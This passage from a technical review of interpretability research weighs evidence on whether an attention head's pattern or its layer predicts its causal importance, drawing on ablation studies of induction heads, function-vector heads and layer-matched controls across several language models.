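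Depth complicates this result too, because the random heads came from all layers. A smaller experiment on Llama-3.1-70B shows how much that might matter. Pinier and colleagues removed the 130 heads that best matched the repetition template, most of which lie in the same stretch of layers, and compared this with removing 130 novelty heads from roughly the same layers.

| Heads removed from Llama-3.1-70B | Number | Fall in accuracy (points) |
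|---|---|---|
| Best match to the novelty template, any layer | 800 | 8 |
| Novelty heads from the repetition heads' layers | 130 | 15 |
| Best match to the repetition template | 130 | 5.5 |

Removing 130 novelty heads from these layers did nearly twice as much damage as removing the 800 best-matching novelty heads from any layer. It also did more damage than removing the repetition heads, although repetition heads had mattered more than novelty heads across the 17 models. Many of the best-matching novelty heads may be in layers where removing any head does little damage. Or the larger set may include some heads that interfere with the right answer, so removing them offsets part of the damage. With 200 test questions, a difference of a few points could also be chance. Pinier and colleagues say that layer-matched controls would help.

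### Predicting mistakes from attention patterns

The studies so far give each head one fixed score, but a head's attention pattern changes with the text. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) tested whether those changes reveal when a model is about to make a mistake. They used three versions of StarCoder2, a model that writes computer code, with 720, 1,152 and 1,920 heads.

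Katzy and colleagues treated each attention pattern as an image and trained a second network, AP-MAE, to fill in missing pieces of it. To do this, AP-MAE compresses the pattern into a short numerical summary. For each head separately, they sorted these summaries into clusters of similar patterns. Each time StarCoder2 predicted a piece of code, they recorded the cluster each head's pattern belonged to, and a classifier used this list to predict whether StarCoder2 was right. Each task's data contained equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, so guessing would succeed half the time. The classifier's accuracy ranged from about 55% for variable names and text strings to just over 70% for line endings.

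The classifier uses each pattern together with the head it came from. It might learn, for example, that a mistake is likely when head 5 in layer 20 shows its third type of pattern. The experiment can't show how much pattern and location each contribute to the prediction. Location alone predicts nothing here, because every input passes through the same heads in the same layers. Patterns alone might predict something, but Katzy and colleagues did not test this, and they couldn't have done so with their labels. They clustered each head separately, so "type 3" in one head has no connection with "type 3" in another. A fair test would need one set of labels for all heads and a classifier that isn't given the location of each pattern.

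They then checked whether the heads most informative to the classifier also affected StarCoder2's predictions. They ranked heads by how strongly their attention patterns indicated a right or wrong answer, using SHAP, a standard method of dividing the credit for a prediction among a classifier's inputs. They zeroed between one and 800 heads from each end of the ranking and tested the model on 1,000 predictions it had got right and 1,000 it had got wrong.

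Zeroing a few heads improved accuracy. The largest gain was on line endings, where the largest model made 271 more correct predictions out of 2,000, or 13.6%. This figure depends on half the test cases being ones the model originally got wrong. For example, an intervention would produce the same gain if it fixed 300 of the 1,000 wrong predictions and spoiled 29 of the 1,000 right ones. If the model were normally right 90% of the time, the same rates would fix 30 predictions and spoil 26 in every 1,000, a net gain of only 4. Accuracy also rose whichever end of the ranking the heads came from, so the direction in which a head's pattern pointed did not predict whether removing it would improve accuracy.

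Zeroing more heads severely reduced performance. The smallest model got every prediction on text strings wrong after losing 100 heads from the end of the ranking associated with mistakes, or 200 from the other end. Zeroing random heads, or heads with almost no credit, reduced performance more gradually. Katzy and colleagues suspect that several circuits compete to produce the answer, so that removing one can help the others until the last of them breaks, but they say that this needs more research.

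The collapse is some evidence that attention patterns can help locate heads the model needs, but only heads whose patterns vary. A head that attends to the previous token on every input would have a single type of pattern and give the classifier no information, even if StarCoder2 could not work without it. The random heads matched the chosen ones in number but not in layer, so the faster collapse could partly reflect which layers the chosen heads were in.

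## Induction heads: one attention pattern found in many layers

Induction heads offer a cleaner test of pattern and layer than a survey of all heads, because a large model has many of them, in many layers, and they all share the same basic attention pattern. If claim (a) is right and this pattern is enough to predict causal importance, induction heads with equally clear patterns should matter about equally. If they don't, the difference must come from something other than the basic pattern, such as a head's layer, what it writes, which components read its output, or finer details of its attention.

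### The induction score

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on a random sequence of tokens that repeats. The head attends to the token that came next the last time (prefix matching), and it raises that token's logit (copying). Later studies often measure only the attention half, with a number called the induction score or prefix-matching score. For a text of $N$ random tokens followed by the same $N$ tokens again, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, define it as

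$$S(h) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=N+1}^{2N-1} A_{i,\;i-N+1}$$

where the $A_{ij}$ are the head's attention shares, as before.

In the text "lamp river chair blue lamp river chair blue", $N = 4$. Suppose a head attends from the second "lamp" to the first "river" with a share of 0.9, from the second "river" to the first "chair" with 0.8, and from the second "chair" to the first "blue" with 0.7. Its score is the average, 0.8. A head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.17 on this text, but less than 0.001 on 1,000 tokens repeated once, the length Bajaj and colleagues used.

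The score, like the attention pattern, leaves out the OV circuit. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, argue that attention alone is enough to identify induction heads, because many heads that have little to do with induction also copy strongly.

### What induction heads match at different depths

Induction heads can differ in which earlier tokens they match to the current one. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found induction heads across all layers of Claude Haiku 3.5, a language model made by Anthropic. The heads in early layers often matched identical tokens, while those in middle layers matched more loosely. In one poem, a head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" had not appeared before. Other heads matched words with their translations or antonyms, "aunt"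 with "uncle", or the first item of one list with the first item of another.

Luger and colleagues decomposed the poetry head's computation into interpretable features and found that the looseness came entirely from the QK circuit, which matched line endings by vowel sound. The OV circuit copied the line break, as it would in a literal induction head. Depth probably explains much of the difference, since only a deeper head can compare sounds or meanings that earlier layers have added to the residual stream. A head's layer can therefore change its function even if the template and the copying stay the same.

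The induction score misses this looser matching because it counts only attention to what followed an identical token, so the head's attention from "gleam" would add nothing to its score. Ranking heads by induction score will therefore tend to favour literal ones, and a low score in the middle of a model is weak evidence that a head doesn't perform induction. Luger and colleagues examined attention and features without ablating the heads, so these examples show that the heads differ in function, but not whether they differ in importance.

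### Function-vector heads

Induction heads attracted attention partly because Olsson and colleagues proposed that they account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict what follows. Their evidence was causal for small models but mostly correlational for large ones. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) tested the proposal in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters by comparing induction heads with function-vector (FV) heads, whose outputs carry information about the task demonstrated by the examples in a prompt.

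Suppose the prompt lists countries with their capitals and ends with "Peru". Yin and Steinhardt measured a head's FV score in three steps:

1. They averaged the head's output over many prompts for the task.
2. They shuffled the answers in a prompt, so that France might come with Tokyo and Japan with Paris. The examples then no longer demonstrated the task.
3. They ran the model on the shuffled prompt with the head's output replaced by the average, and measured how much the probability of "Lima" rose.

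In symbols, with $\tilde p$ for the shuffled prompt, $y$ for the right answer and $\bar h_t$ for the head's average output on task $t$,

$$S_{FV}(h) = P(y \mid \tilde p,\ \mathrm{do}(h = \bar h_t)) - P(y \mid \tilde p)$$

The FV score is a form of activation patching, whereas the induction score only describes attention. Comparing FV heads with induction heads therefore also compares a causal score with a pattern score as ways of finding important heads. To guard against circularity, Yin and Steinhardt computed FV scores on 26 tasks and tested the effects of ablation on 19 others.

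A model's induction heads were the top 2% of its heads by induction score, and its function vector (FV) heads were the top 2% by FV score. The two groups had no heads in common in seven of the 12 models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. The scores were still related, since in most models FV heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score, and induction heads ranked similarly for FV score.

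Yin and Steinhardt then used mean ablation to remove between 1% and 20% of a model's heads, in order of either score, and gave the model ten examples of each task. Removing FV heads reduced accuracy more than removing induction heads, and the difference grew with model size. Removing induction heads still did more damage than removing random heads. To see whether the overlap was responsible, they repeated the experiment but spared the top 2% of FV heads when removing induction heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now did about as much damage as removing random heads. Removing FV heads still reduced accuracy substantially. The two kinds of head had similar effects only in the smallest model.

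This is strong evidence against claim (a), since many heads with very clear induction patterns contributed little to these tasks. It offers little support for claim (b). FV heads tended to be in slightly deeper layers, but the difference was mostly small, and it was clearly significant in only one model (p = 0.02) and borderline in two others (p = 0.05). In the two largest models, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 2 7B, the p-values were 0.68 and 0.83, though one would expect a large gap there if depth explained the difference in importance.

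FV heads' outputs seem to explain more of their importance than their layers do. Yin and Steinhardt summed the average outputs of a model's FV heads for a task and inserted the result into the residual stream a third of the way through the layers. With shuffled prompts, this restored most of the accuracy that each model had with proper examples, except in Pythia 2.8B. The outputs came from heads in several layers but worked when inserted at a single layer, so the task information doesn't have to enter the stream at each head's own layer.

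### Tasks that depend on induction heads

Crosbie and Shutova had earlier found much larger effects from removing induction heads. They tested Llama-3-8B, which has 1,024 heads, and InternLM2-20B, which has 2,304. In one task, the model had to label four-letter sequences as "Foo" if two letters alternated, as in X H X H, and "Bar" if the letters were random. They mean-ablated the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores and compared this with ablating randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

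They also tested whether the heads' contribution depended on the induction pattern itself. Using attention knockout, they left the heads in place but blocked their attention to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token or of similar ones. On this task, this included attention from the final colon to the labels after earlier colons. The table shows accuracy with ten examples in the prompt. Guessing would give about 50%.

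| Intervention | Llama-3-8B | InternLM2-20B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 88.1% |
| Remove top 1% by score | 59.7% | 73.4% |
| Block induction attention in the same 1% | 65.3% | 72.1% |
| Remove random 1% from the same layers | 85.9% | 86.9% |
| Remove top 3% by score | 51.5% | 72.5% |
| Block induction attention in the same 3% | 58.7% | 61.2% |
| Remove random 3% from the same layers | 79.7% | 84.1% |

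Removing about ten heads with a clear induction pattern from Llama-3-8B lowered accuracy by 31.6 percentage points, the largest fall from a 1% ablation in any of the pattern tasks. Removing the same number of random heads from the same layers lowered it by only 5.4 points. Layer alone can't explain that difference. Within those layers, heads with a clear induction pattern were more important for this task.

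In Llama-3-8B, blocking the induction heads' attention pattern did nearly as much damage as removing the heads, so most of their contribution depended on where they attended. In InternLM2-20B, blocking the pattern in 3% of heads did more damage than removing those heads. A blocked head must still attend somewhere and may write misleading information into the residual stream, whereas a mean-ablated head always writes the same average.

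Bajaj and colleagues used an even simpler test of copying. They gave base and instruction-tuned versions of four models 500 common words in random order, followed by a repeat of the word in the middle. They measured the probability each model gave to the word that had followed it the first time. In the instruction-tuned Mistral model, this probability was about 4%. Removing the 100 heads with the highest induction scores reduced it to 1.4%, while removing 100 random heads raised it to 6.9%. *Beyond Semantics* (2025), an earlier study of the same tendency, also found that removing top induction heads reduced it much more consistently than removing random heads did.

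However, removing higher-scoring heads did not always have a larger effect. In the base version of Gemma, removing the top 20 heads reduced the probability only from 7.1% to 5.3%, but removing the next ten as well reduced it to 0.2%. Either some of those ten mattered more than the heads above them, or the heads could replace one another until too few remained. Removing 100 random heads from the same model also reduced the probability to 0.5%, so a large drop is not specific to induction heads.

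The experiment has two weaknesses as a test of layer and pattern. Bajaj and colleagues chose random heads from outside the top 300 by induction score but did not match them to the induction heads by layer. The induction scores they report are also surprisingly uniform. The average head in base Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.34, with a standard deviation of 0.05, whereas Crosbie and Shutova found that only about 3% of heads in the closely related Llama-3-8B scored 0.3 or more. The two studies may therefore not have selected the same kind of head.

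Bajaj and colleagues also removed heads from only the top or only the bottom half of the layers. In both cases, the copying tendency fell less than when they removed the same number of induction heads from the whole model. They conclude that the heads responsible are spread throughout the model's depth. The data fit this conclusion, but a set taken from half the layers will usually include heads with lower scores, which could also make the effect smaller.

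In a second task, the instruction-tuned Llama model saw lists of 14 letters, each followed by a copy, and had to copy a new list. When it recalled a letter, it normally gave the correct next letter with a probability of 0.98. Removing 50 induction heads reduced this to 0.28, while removing 50 random heads reduced it to 0.90. The results were noisier for the base model, where removing 25 random heads did slightly more damage than removing 25 induction heads.

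### Why the results differ

The studies reach different conclusions about the importance of induction heads partly because they asked different things of them.

| Study | What the model had to do | Comparison heads | Effect of removing induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and Steinhardt | Perform varied tasks from examples, including translation and recall of facts | Random heads from all layers | About the same as random in models above a billion parameters, if the top FV heads stay |
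| Crosbie and Shutova | Recognise a pattern and give a label shown in the prompt | Random heads from the same layers | Much larger than random |
| Bajaj and colleagues | Repeat an arbitrary sequence | Random heads outside the top 300 by score | Larger than random in most models |

A head that copies from the prompt can supply "Foo" or the next letter of a list, but not the German translation of a new word, because the translation usually isn't in the prompt. A head with the same attention pattern and OV circuit can therefore be essential for one task and nearly irrelevant to another.

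Yin and Steinhardt suggest another explanation, that earlier studies attributed the effects of FV heads to induction heads because some heads are both. Crosbie and Shutova did not exclude such heads. Their attention knockout doesn't rule out this explanation, since an FV head that gathers information about the task from earlier labels would also fail if it couldn't attend to them. But if the overlap in Llama-3-8B were the 5–15% that Yin and Steinhardt found in some models, only about one of the ten heads removed would be both. Overlap could then explain the 31.6-point fall only if that head were extremely important.

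The choice of random heads may also matter. Yin and Steinhardt's main comparison draws them from all layers. If the first layers contain a few heads that the model needs for almost everything, removing random heads will sometimes do severe damage, and induction heads could look unimportant by comparison. Yin and Steinhardt also tried concentrating the random heads in one layer at a time, but this doesn't match the induction heads, which are spread over several layers.

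The result also depends on how in-context learning is measured. Olsson and colleagues used loss rather than task accuracy, comparing the loss on the 500th token of a text with the loss on the 50th to see how much the extra context improved prediction. When Yin and Steinhardt used this measure, their result reversed in models with more than 345 million parameters. Removing induction heads had a larger effect than removing FV heads, although the difference shrank as models grew.

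*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same reversal in three models: a standard one, one that gained layers during training, and one that runs some of its layers twice. With 9% of heads removed, the damage from losing FV heads levelled off after the early part of the text, while the damage from losing induction heads kept growing. This makes sense if induction heads become more useful when there is more text to copy from. When the researchers removed larger fractions of induction heads while sparing FV heads, the damage was greater in the two modified models than in the standard one. The importance of induction heads thus depended on how the rest of the model was built, as claim (c) predicts.

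### Changes in a head's pattern during training

A head stays in the same layer throughout training, but its attention pattern can change. In the seven Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and FV heads after about 16,000. Many of the eventual FV heads, such as L8H17 in Pythia 6.9B, began with strong induction patterns, which faded as their FV scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed from an FV head into an induction head.

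They suggest that induction may be a step towards the more complex FV mechanism. Alternatively, an FV head might still perform induction alongside other functions, but score lower on induction because its attention has become more varied. But removing FV heads with low induction scores still caused large losses, which is hard to explain if their contribution depends on still performing induction.

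Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, tested what happens to a head's importance when its induction pattern fades. Xu tracked three models with about a billion active parameters and selected heads whose attention to the induction target was at least 50 times a baseline for other tokens. Of the heads that met this threshold early in training or at the end, only about a third met it at both times. Some heads that lost the pattern became attention sinks, which attend to the first token regardless of the text. Others became duplicate-token heads, which attend to the earlier occurrence of the current token instead of the token after it.

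Xu removed groups of these heads and measured the models' ability to continue repeated random text, using random heads from the same layers as controls. The former induction heads that had become attention sinks no longer mattered, but those that had become duplicate-token heads did. Finding the earlier occurrence of a token is one step towards finding what followed it, so duplicate-token heads could still contribute to copying. A search for the induction pattern alone would have missed them, but in this case the heads' new patterns helped to separate those that still mattered from those that did not.

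Making the induction pattern stronger doesn't necessarily make a model more reliant on it. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) trained models with 130 million to 1 billion parameters on ordinary text, with or without added snippets in which a sequence of 20 random tokens appeared twice. The snippets made induction heads more active but did not consistently improve performance on tasks with examples in the prompt.

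They then removed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer and compared the damage with that from removing random heads in each layer. Removing induction heads did more damage, but the largest relative loss was in the models trained on ordinary text alone. Sabry and Belz infer that training on the snippets spread induction over more heads, which could substitute for one another. A head can thus have a strong induction score even if removing it barely harms the model.

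### Induction heads in the same layer

Differences between induction heads in the same layer can't come from depth. *Not all induction heads are created equal* (Saanum and Schulz, 2025) examined five induction heads in layer 15 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, chosen for their similar attention patterns. The input repeated a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times. Head 1 attended mostly to the latest copy, head 6 attended most to the first, and head 4 divided its attention roughly equally among all of them. Head 7 also used all the copies but attended to the words around the expected one.

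When Saanum and Schulz scrambled the third copy, heads 4 and 7 almost stopped attending to it. They then made three scrambled versions of the phrase and repeated each three times in a mixed order. The same word now had different successors in different versions, so matching a single word was not enough to predict the next one. At first, head 7 attended to successors from all three versions. After the third repetition, it mostly attended to successors from the version that matched the current text.

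These differences must come from the heads' own weights. The usual induction score would miss many of them, because a sequence repeated only once contains just one earlier copy. Saanum and Schulz did not ablate the heads, so their results don't show whether these differences affect importance. But if two heads in a layer have equal scores and unequal effects, the reason may be their OV circuits, their full attention patterns, or both.

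### Random tokens and ordinary text

A head with a high induction score on repeated random tokens may behave quite differently on ordinary text. The post *Some common confusion about induction heads* suggests that some heads use meaning and grammar when they can, and fall back on induction when only repetition helps predict the next token. The post also distinguishes two uses of "induction head" that researchers often conflate, one for a head's behaviour and one for its mechanism. A head can behave like an induction head on random tokens without using the two-layer induction circuit, so a high score doesn't establish how the head works.

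In GPT-2 small, L5H5, L6H9, L9H6 and L9H9 all rank in the top 10% for both prefix matching and copying on random tokens. But when the model has to complete a sentence with the right person's name, L5H5 and L6H9 contribute through later heads, while L9H6 and L9H9 copy the name to the output. The prefix-matching and copying scores alone would not reveal this difference. A discussion below the post also describes heads in GPT-2 small that depend heavily on distant context but have low induction scores.

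Luger and colleagues found a similar problem with heads that researchers had first studied on a narrow task. An early head in Claude Haiku 3.5 seemed to help calculate the width of a line of text. On more varied text, it also linked the parts of long words and years that the model splits into two tokens, such as "1" and "776". In another case, a head at the token "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" attended strongly to a seemingly unrelated word, "a". It was responding to information about Zambia that an earlier head had written at that "a". Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08. The word "a" was the same in both texts, so a template based only on tokens could not have identified what the head was matching.

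## Ablations compared with other heads from the same layer

Heads in the same layer can have different attention patterns, but only an ablation can show whether they differ in causal importance. Crosbie and Shutova tested this for induction heads by comparing the effect of ablating them with the effect of ablating other heads from the same layers. Other researchers have made this comparison for heads chosen in other ways, and the conclusions it can support depend on how they chose the heads.

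### How a layer-matched control works

Suppose a chosen set $S$ contains three heads from layer 0, one from layer 1 and one from layer 11. Each control set then also contains three heads from layer 0, one from layer 1 and one from layer 11, drawn at random from the heads outside $S$. Let $I(S)$ be the effect of removing the chosen heads, $I_{\text{layer}}$ the average effect over many layer-matched sets, and $I_{\text{any}}$ the average effect of removing the same number of heads from anywhere in the model. Then

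$$I(S) - I_{\text{any}} = \big(I_{\text{layer}} - I_{\text{any}}\big) + \big(I(S) - I_{\text{layer}}\big)$$

The difference $I_{\text{layer}} - I_{\text{any}}$ is the part of the excess that comes from choosing those layers, and $I(S) - I_{\text{layer}}$ is the part that comes from choosing those heads within them. If importance depended only on layer, heads in the same layer would be interchangeable and $I(S) - I_{\text{layer}}$ would be zero. If ablating a set clearly does more damage than ablating its layer-matched controls, some property of its heads besides layer matters.

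That property could be the heads' attention patterns, what they write, or how later components respond to it. If a researcher chose the heads because removing them did the most damage, removing them will usually do more damage than removing the controls, whatever the reason, so the comparison tests only claim (b). Choosing heads by attention pattern also tests claim (a), because it shows whether the pattern predicts importance among heads in the same layer. The vision-language study *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) makes the comparison stricter by also matching control heads on how much they attend to the image.

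A researcher needs to draw many control sets, because any one may happen to contain unusually important or unimportant heads. If $k$ of $B$ control sets do at least as much damage as the chosen heads, the usual estimate of the p-value is $(k+1)/(B+1)$.

A same-layer control fails when the chosen set is too large. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) examines how large groups of heads, called communities, contribute to continuing repeated text. In Pythia-2.8B, one community contains 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, including more than half of the heads in 17 layers, which leaves too few other heads in those layers to form a separate control set. The layer-matched set therefore shared 222 heads with the community. Removing that set eliminated 90.5% of the model's gain from repetition, compared with 97.1% for the community. Removing a set of the same size drawn only from the remaining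 heads eliminated 2.9%, but that set did not match the community's layers. Neither comparison can separate the effect of the heads from the effect of their layers.

In another model, GPT-Neo, removing layer-matched random sets destroyed 97.1% of the gain, so removing a chosen set could hardly have done more damage. Removing random sets matched only for size destroyed 63.5%. The difference suggests that the choice of layers can greatly affect the damage from removing many heads at once.

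### The most damaging heads in GPT-2 small

In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Juli Huang applied layer-matched controls to a much smaller set of heads. GPT-2 small had to complete sequences such as "lamp river chair blue. lamp river chair", where the right answer is "blue". Huang zeroed each of the 144 heads one at a time on 100 examples and picked the five whose removal most reduced the log-probability of the right answer. They were L0H0, L0H7, L0H10, L1H3 and L11H0. Huang measured their effects on 100 new examples, so that heads that had ranked high only by chance would lose their advantage.

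Huang compared these five heads with 1,000 random sets of five and 1,000 layer-matched sets, and repeated the procedure on DistilGPT2, a related model with 6 layers of 12 heads. The table shows the average loss in nats per head removed.

| Model | Five chosen heads | Random heads | Layer-matched heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.412 | 0.029 | 0.051 |
| DistilGPT2 | 0.586 | 0.080 | 0.054 |

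In GPT-2 small, a loss of 0.412 nats lowers the typical probability of the right answer from about 0.44 to 0.29. None of the 1,000 layer-matched sets had an average effect that large (p = 0.001).

Ablating the chosen heads did 0.412 − 0.029 = 0.383 nats more damage than ablating random heads. Ablating layer-matched heads did only 0.051 − 0.029 = 0.022 nats more damage than ablating random heads, so the choice of layers accounts for about 6% of the excess. In DistilGPT2, ablating layer-matched heads did slightly less damage than ablating random ones, so the choice of layers explains none of the excess in that model.

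The 6% figure depends on whether the comparison sets can include the chosen heads. Huang's random sets could include them, but the layer-matched sets could not. Excluding them from the random sets too would lower the random average to about 0.015 nats and raise the share due to layer to about 9%. One could also argue that layer 0's average should include its chosen heads, because the layer contains three of the five most damaging heads. If the five heads had equal effects, and the other heads in their layers also had equal effects, the share would then rise to about 23%. In all of these calculations, most of the excess comes from differences between heads in the same layer.

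This is good evidence against the strong form of claim (b), but it is weak evidence for or against claim (a), because Huang chose the heads by their effects rather than their attention patterns.

The list of heads is evidence against one simple pattern-based search. The task suits induction heads, but three of the five heads are in layer 0, too early to act as the induction head in an induction circuit. None of the four heads that scored well for prefix matching and copying on random tokens (L5H5, L6H9, L9H6 and L9H9) were in the top five. Huang removed only one head at a time, though, and the induction heads may be able to replace one another. Zeroing a head in layer 0 changes the input to every later layer and could disrupt many computations at once.

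To check for such general disruption, Huang also measured the heads' effects on simple addition, which GPT-2 small never got right. Ablating the five heads lowered the log-probability of the right sum by about 0.27 nats, and the difference between the two tasks was 0.139 nats. Random sets of heads matched or exceeded this difference often enough that it could be chance (p = 0.078). In a larger run with 500 examples per task, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274). The five heads clearly matter for copying, but they may matter as much for other tasks.

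In DistilGPT2, the chosen heads' effects were much more specific to copying (a difference of 0.492 nats, p = 0.001). But for both models, the specificity test used random heads from any layer. Since most of the five chosen heads in GPT-2 small are in the first two layers, where general disruption seems most likely, a test using random heads from the same layers would have been more informative.

### Ablating the wrong thing

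Huang also found a programming error that could invalidate this kind of comparison. To remove one head, a program must zero that head's values before the layer multiplies them by $W_O$. The existing code Huang was checking instead zeroed a slice of the layer's attention output after the multiplication. Every coordinate of that output contains contributions from all the heads, so the code removed part of every head's contribution instead of removing one head entirely.

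In GPT-2 small, the effects measured with the wrong method barely correlated with those from the correct one (r = 0.057), and the two methods' top five heads did not overlap. The correlation in DistilGPT2 was 0.001. The faulty code still intervenes in the right layer, so a study using it could detect real differences between layers. But it would scramble the differences between heads within a layer, making attention pattern seem unrelated to importance even if the two were closely linked.

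### A pattern score in Gemma 4 31B

Bektursun (2026), in *Borrowed Geometry*, tested a score based on attention patterns. The study is a preprint by an independent researcher and uses one language model, Gemma 4 31B, which has 60 layers of 32 heads. Bektursun froze the weights of layers 24 to 29, which contain 192 heads. Small trainable components around these layers let them process bit strings and data from simulated robots, although the model had been trained only on text.

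The copying score measures how much a head attends to earlier words that match the current one, averaged over 95 English sentences. Despite its name, it doesn't measure whether the head copies anything.

Bektursun zeroed each head on four bit-string tasks: copying a string, recalling a stored item from a cue, adding binary numbers and predicting the next state of a simple rule-based pattern. Picking the one or two most damaging heads for each task gave five different heads. Four of them (L26H28, L27H2, L27H3 and L27H28) were among the 38 heads with the highest copying scores, and the fifth ranked 114th. If copying scores were unrelated to importance, at least four of the five would be in the top 38 about 0.6% of the time.

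A score computed on English text therefore seems to help locate heads that matter for tasks without any text. However, all four of these heads are in layers 26 and 27. If heads in those two layers tend to have both higher copying scores and larger effects, depth could produce the overlap, as in the surveys of whole models. Shuffling the copying scores only within each layer would control for depth, but Bektursun checked the result by shuffling them among all 192 heads.

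A second experiment did hold the layer fixed. Using only layer 26 of Gemma, Bektursun trained a system to control a simulated robot that manipulates cubes. All 32 heads were therefore at the same depth and had the same components after them. The table shows how often the system succeeded in 30 attempts with one head ablated.

| Head zeroed | Copying score | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
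| None | | 19 | 63.3% |
| L26H28 | Highest in the layer | 3 | 10.0% |
| L26H5 | Low | 14 | 46.7% |

Ablating L26H28 lowered the success rate by 53.3 percentage points, 3.2 times as much as ablating L26H5, but this result came from only 30 attempts with one trained system. When Bektursun trained five systems from different random starting points, ablating L26H28 had a larger effect than ablating L26H5 in all of them, by an average factor of 1.82 (one-tailed p = 0.039). The original factor of 3.2 was the highest of the five.

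Using L26H5 as the control also made L26H28's effect look larger by comparison. When Bektursun zeroed each head in the layer, the average drop was 25.9 points, compared with 16.7 for L26H5. L26H28 caused the fourth-largest drop of the 32 heads. Bektursun then compared it with the three heads whose output weights were closest to its own in overall size. Their average drop was 45.6 points, so L26H28 did only 1.2 times as much damage, and two of the three did more. The size of a head's output weights may therefore explain some of its importance, although none of the four properties Bektursun combined in one regression, including the copying score, was a significant predictor.

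Across all 32 heads, removing those with higher copying scores tended to do *less* damage. Bektursun reports a rank correlation of +0.37 between copying score and change in success (p = 0.039), with drops in success recorded as negative numbers. L26H28 was an exception to this trend. Someone who had tested only L26H28 and L26H5 would have concluded that a higher copying score predicts greater importance within the layer, the opposite of the overall trend.

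The copying score therefore identified important heads across six layers but failed within the one layer where Bektursun tested it fully. This would be expected if the score's success across layers came from depth, but the two results come from different tasks, so they don't prove it. Bektursun computed the score on English sentences, and a head may attend quite differently on robot data. The negative correlation shows that a head's pattern on English text was a poor guide to its importance for the robot, but its pattern on the robot data might have been a better one.

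### The same heads on other tasks

On another task, controlling a simulated walking figure, zeroing the heads with high copying scores did no more damage than zeroing control heads from the same layers. The tested system used layers 25 to 29 and had a baseline score of 69.9. Zeroing any one of the four high-copying heads lowered the score by between 6.4 and 24.9 points, while zeroing the two control heads one at a time lowered it by 19.6 and 25.3 points. The largest drop came from L26H5, a control head that had mattered little for moving cubes.

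Bektursun had predicted this because the walking task appeared to rely on layer 24. Used alone, layer 24 scored 73.8, compared with 65.9 for either layer 26 or layer 27. But the tested system did not include layer 24, and in an earlier comparison, dropping that layer from the full set of six had raised the average score from 76.2 to 77.8. Layer 24 may be the best single layer for walking but unnecessary when others are available. The experiment shows that two heads in the same layer can swap places in importance when the task changes, but not that reliance on layer 24 caused the swap.

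A head's importance could change even when the task stayed the same. In one system trained to recall items from cues, zeroing L27H2 alone raised the error rate by 0.097. In a retrained system, zeroing all four named heads together raised it only from 0.05 to 0.07. Gemma's heads had the same weights and layers in both systems, so the difference must come from the trained components around them. Those components supply the input and read the output, so they may also have changed where the heads attended.

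The results also depended on the type of ablation. Zeroing L27H28 impaired bit-string copying more than zeroing any other head, but replacing its output with its output on a different string left the answers unchanged. The system may depend on a part of this head's output that is the same for every string, or zeroing may have given later layers an unusual input. For recall, the same kind of replacement affected two heads in the same layer differently. Replacing L27H2's output with its output on a different input reduced agreement with the original answer from 94% to 56%, close to chance, while replacing L27H5's output had no effect.

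### Heads that find abstract rules

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) also chose heads by their effects, but compared them with the least important heads in the same layers (*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*). They gave Llama3-70B three-item sequences that followed one of two rules, ABA or ABB. For example, after "lamp river lamp" and "chair blue chair", the correct completion of "stone glass" is "stone". The model saw two complete examples before each question and answered 95% of the questions correctly.

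To find heads that represent the rule, they patched outputs between prompts in which the same word played a different role, as A in one and B in the other. To find heads that represent the words themselves, they used prompts with the same rule but swapped the words in the last example. They identified three groups:

- **Symbol abstraction heads**, in early layers, mark each word's role in its example.
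- **Symbolic induction heads**, in middle layers, work out which role comes next.
- **Retrieval heads**, in later layers, find the word that has that role in the current example.

Yang, Campbell and colleagues then removed heads from each group in order of their patching effects, and the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. As a control, they removed a different head from the same layer in place of each of these, choosing the one with the smallest patching effect. They had to remove almost all the heads in the model this way before the probability fell as far.

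This shows that a few heads in a layer can be essential while many others are dispensable, so being in an early, middle or late layer doesn't by itself make a head important. But the comparison used the lowest-scoring heads rather than typical ones, and the gap would probably be smaller with random heads from the same layers. The ablations also used only 20 prompts, though these were separate from the 20 used to choose the heads.

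The important heads had distinctive attention patterns. In the retrieval group, the ten heads with the largest effects attended mainly to the word that the model was about to produce. But Yang, Campbell and colleagues examined these patterns after selecting the heads, so the averages don't show how many unimportant heads attend in the same way. Some may, since Pinier and colleagues' novelty heads attended to the right answer but were not important.

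A search for ordinary induction heads would not have found the symbolic ones. Across the model, heads' patching effects as symbolic induction heads correlated at only 0.13 with their prefix-matching scores but at 0.82 with their function-vector (FV) scores, which suggests that symbolic induction heads and FV heads are largely the same. This fits Yin and Steinhardt's finding that a score based on what a head writes is a better guide to its importance on such tasks than the induction pattern.

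### Receiver heads in reasoning models

The most direct test of claim (a) among these studies is of "receiver heads", which researchers choose entirely by attention pattern. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) studies models that write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Some heads in these models focus on a few earlier sentences, often ones that set out a plan or reconsider an earlier step.

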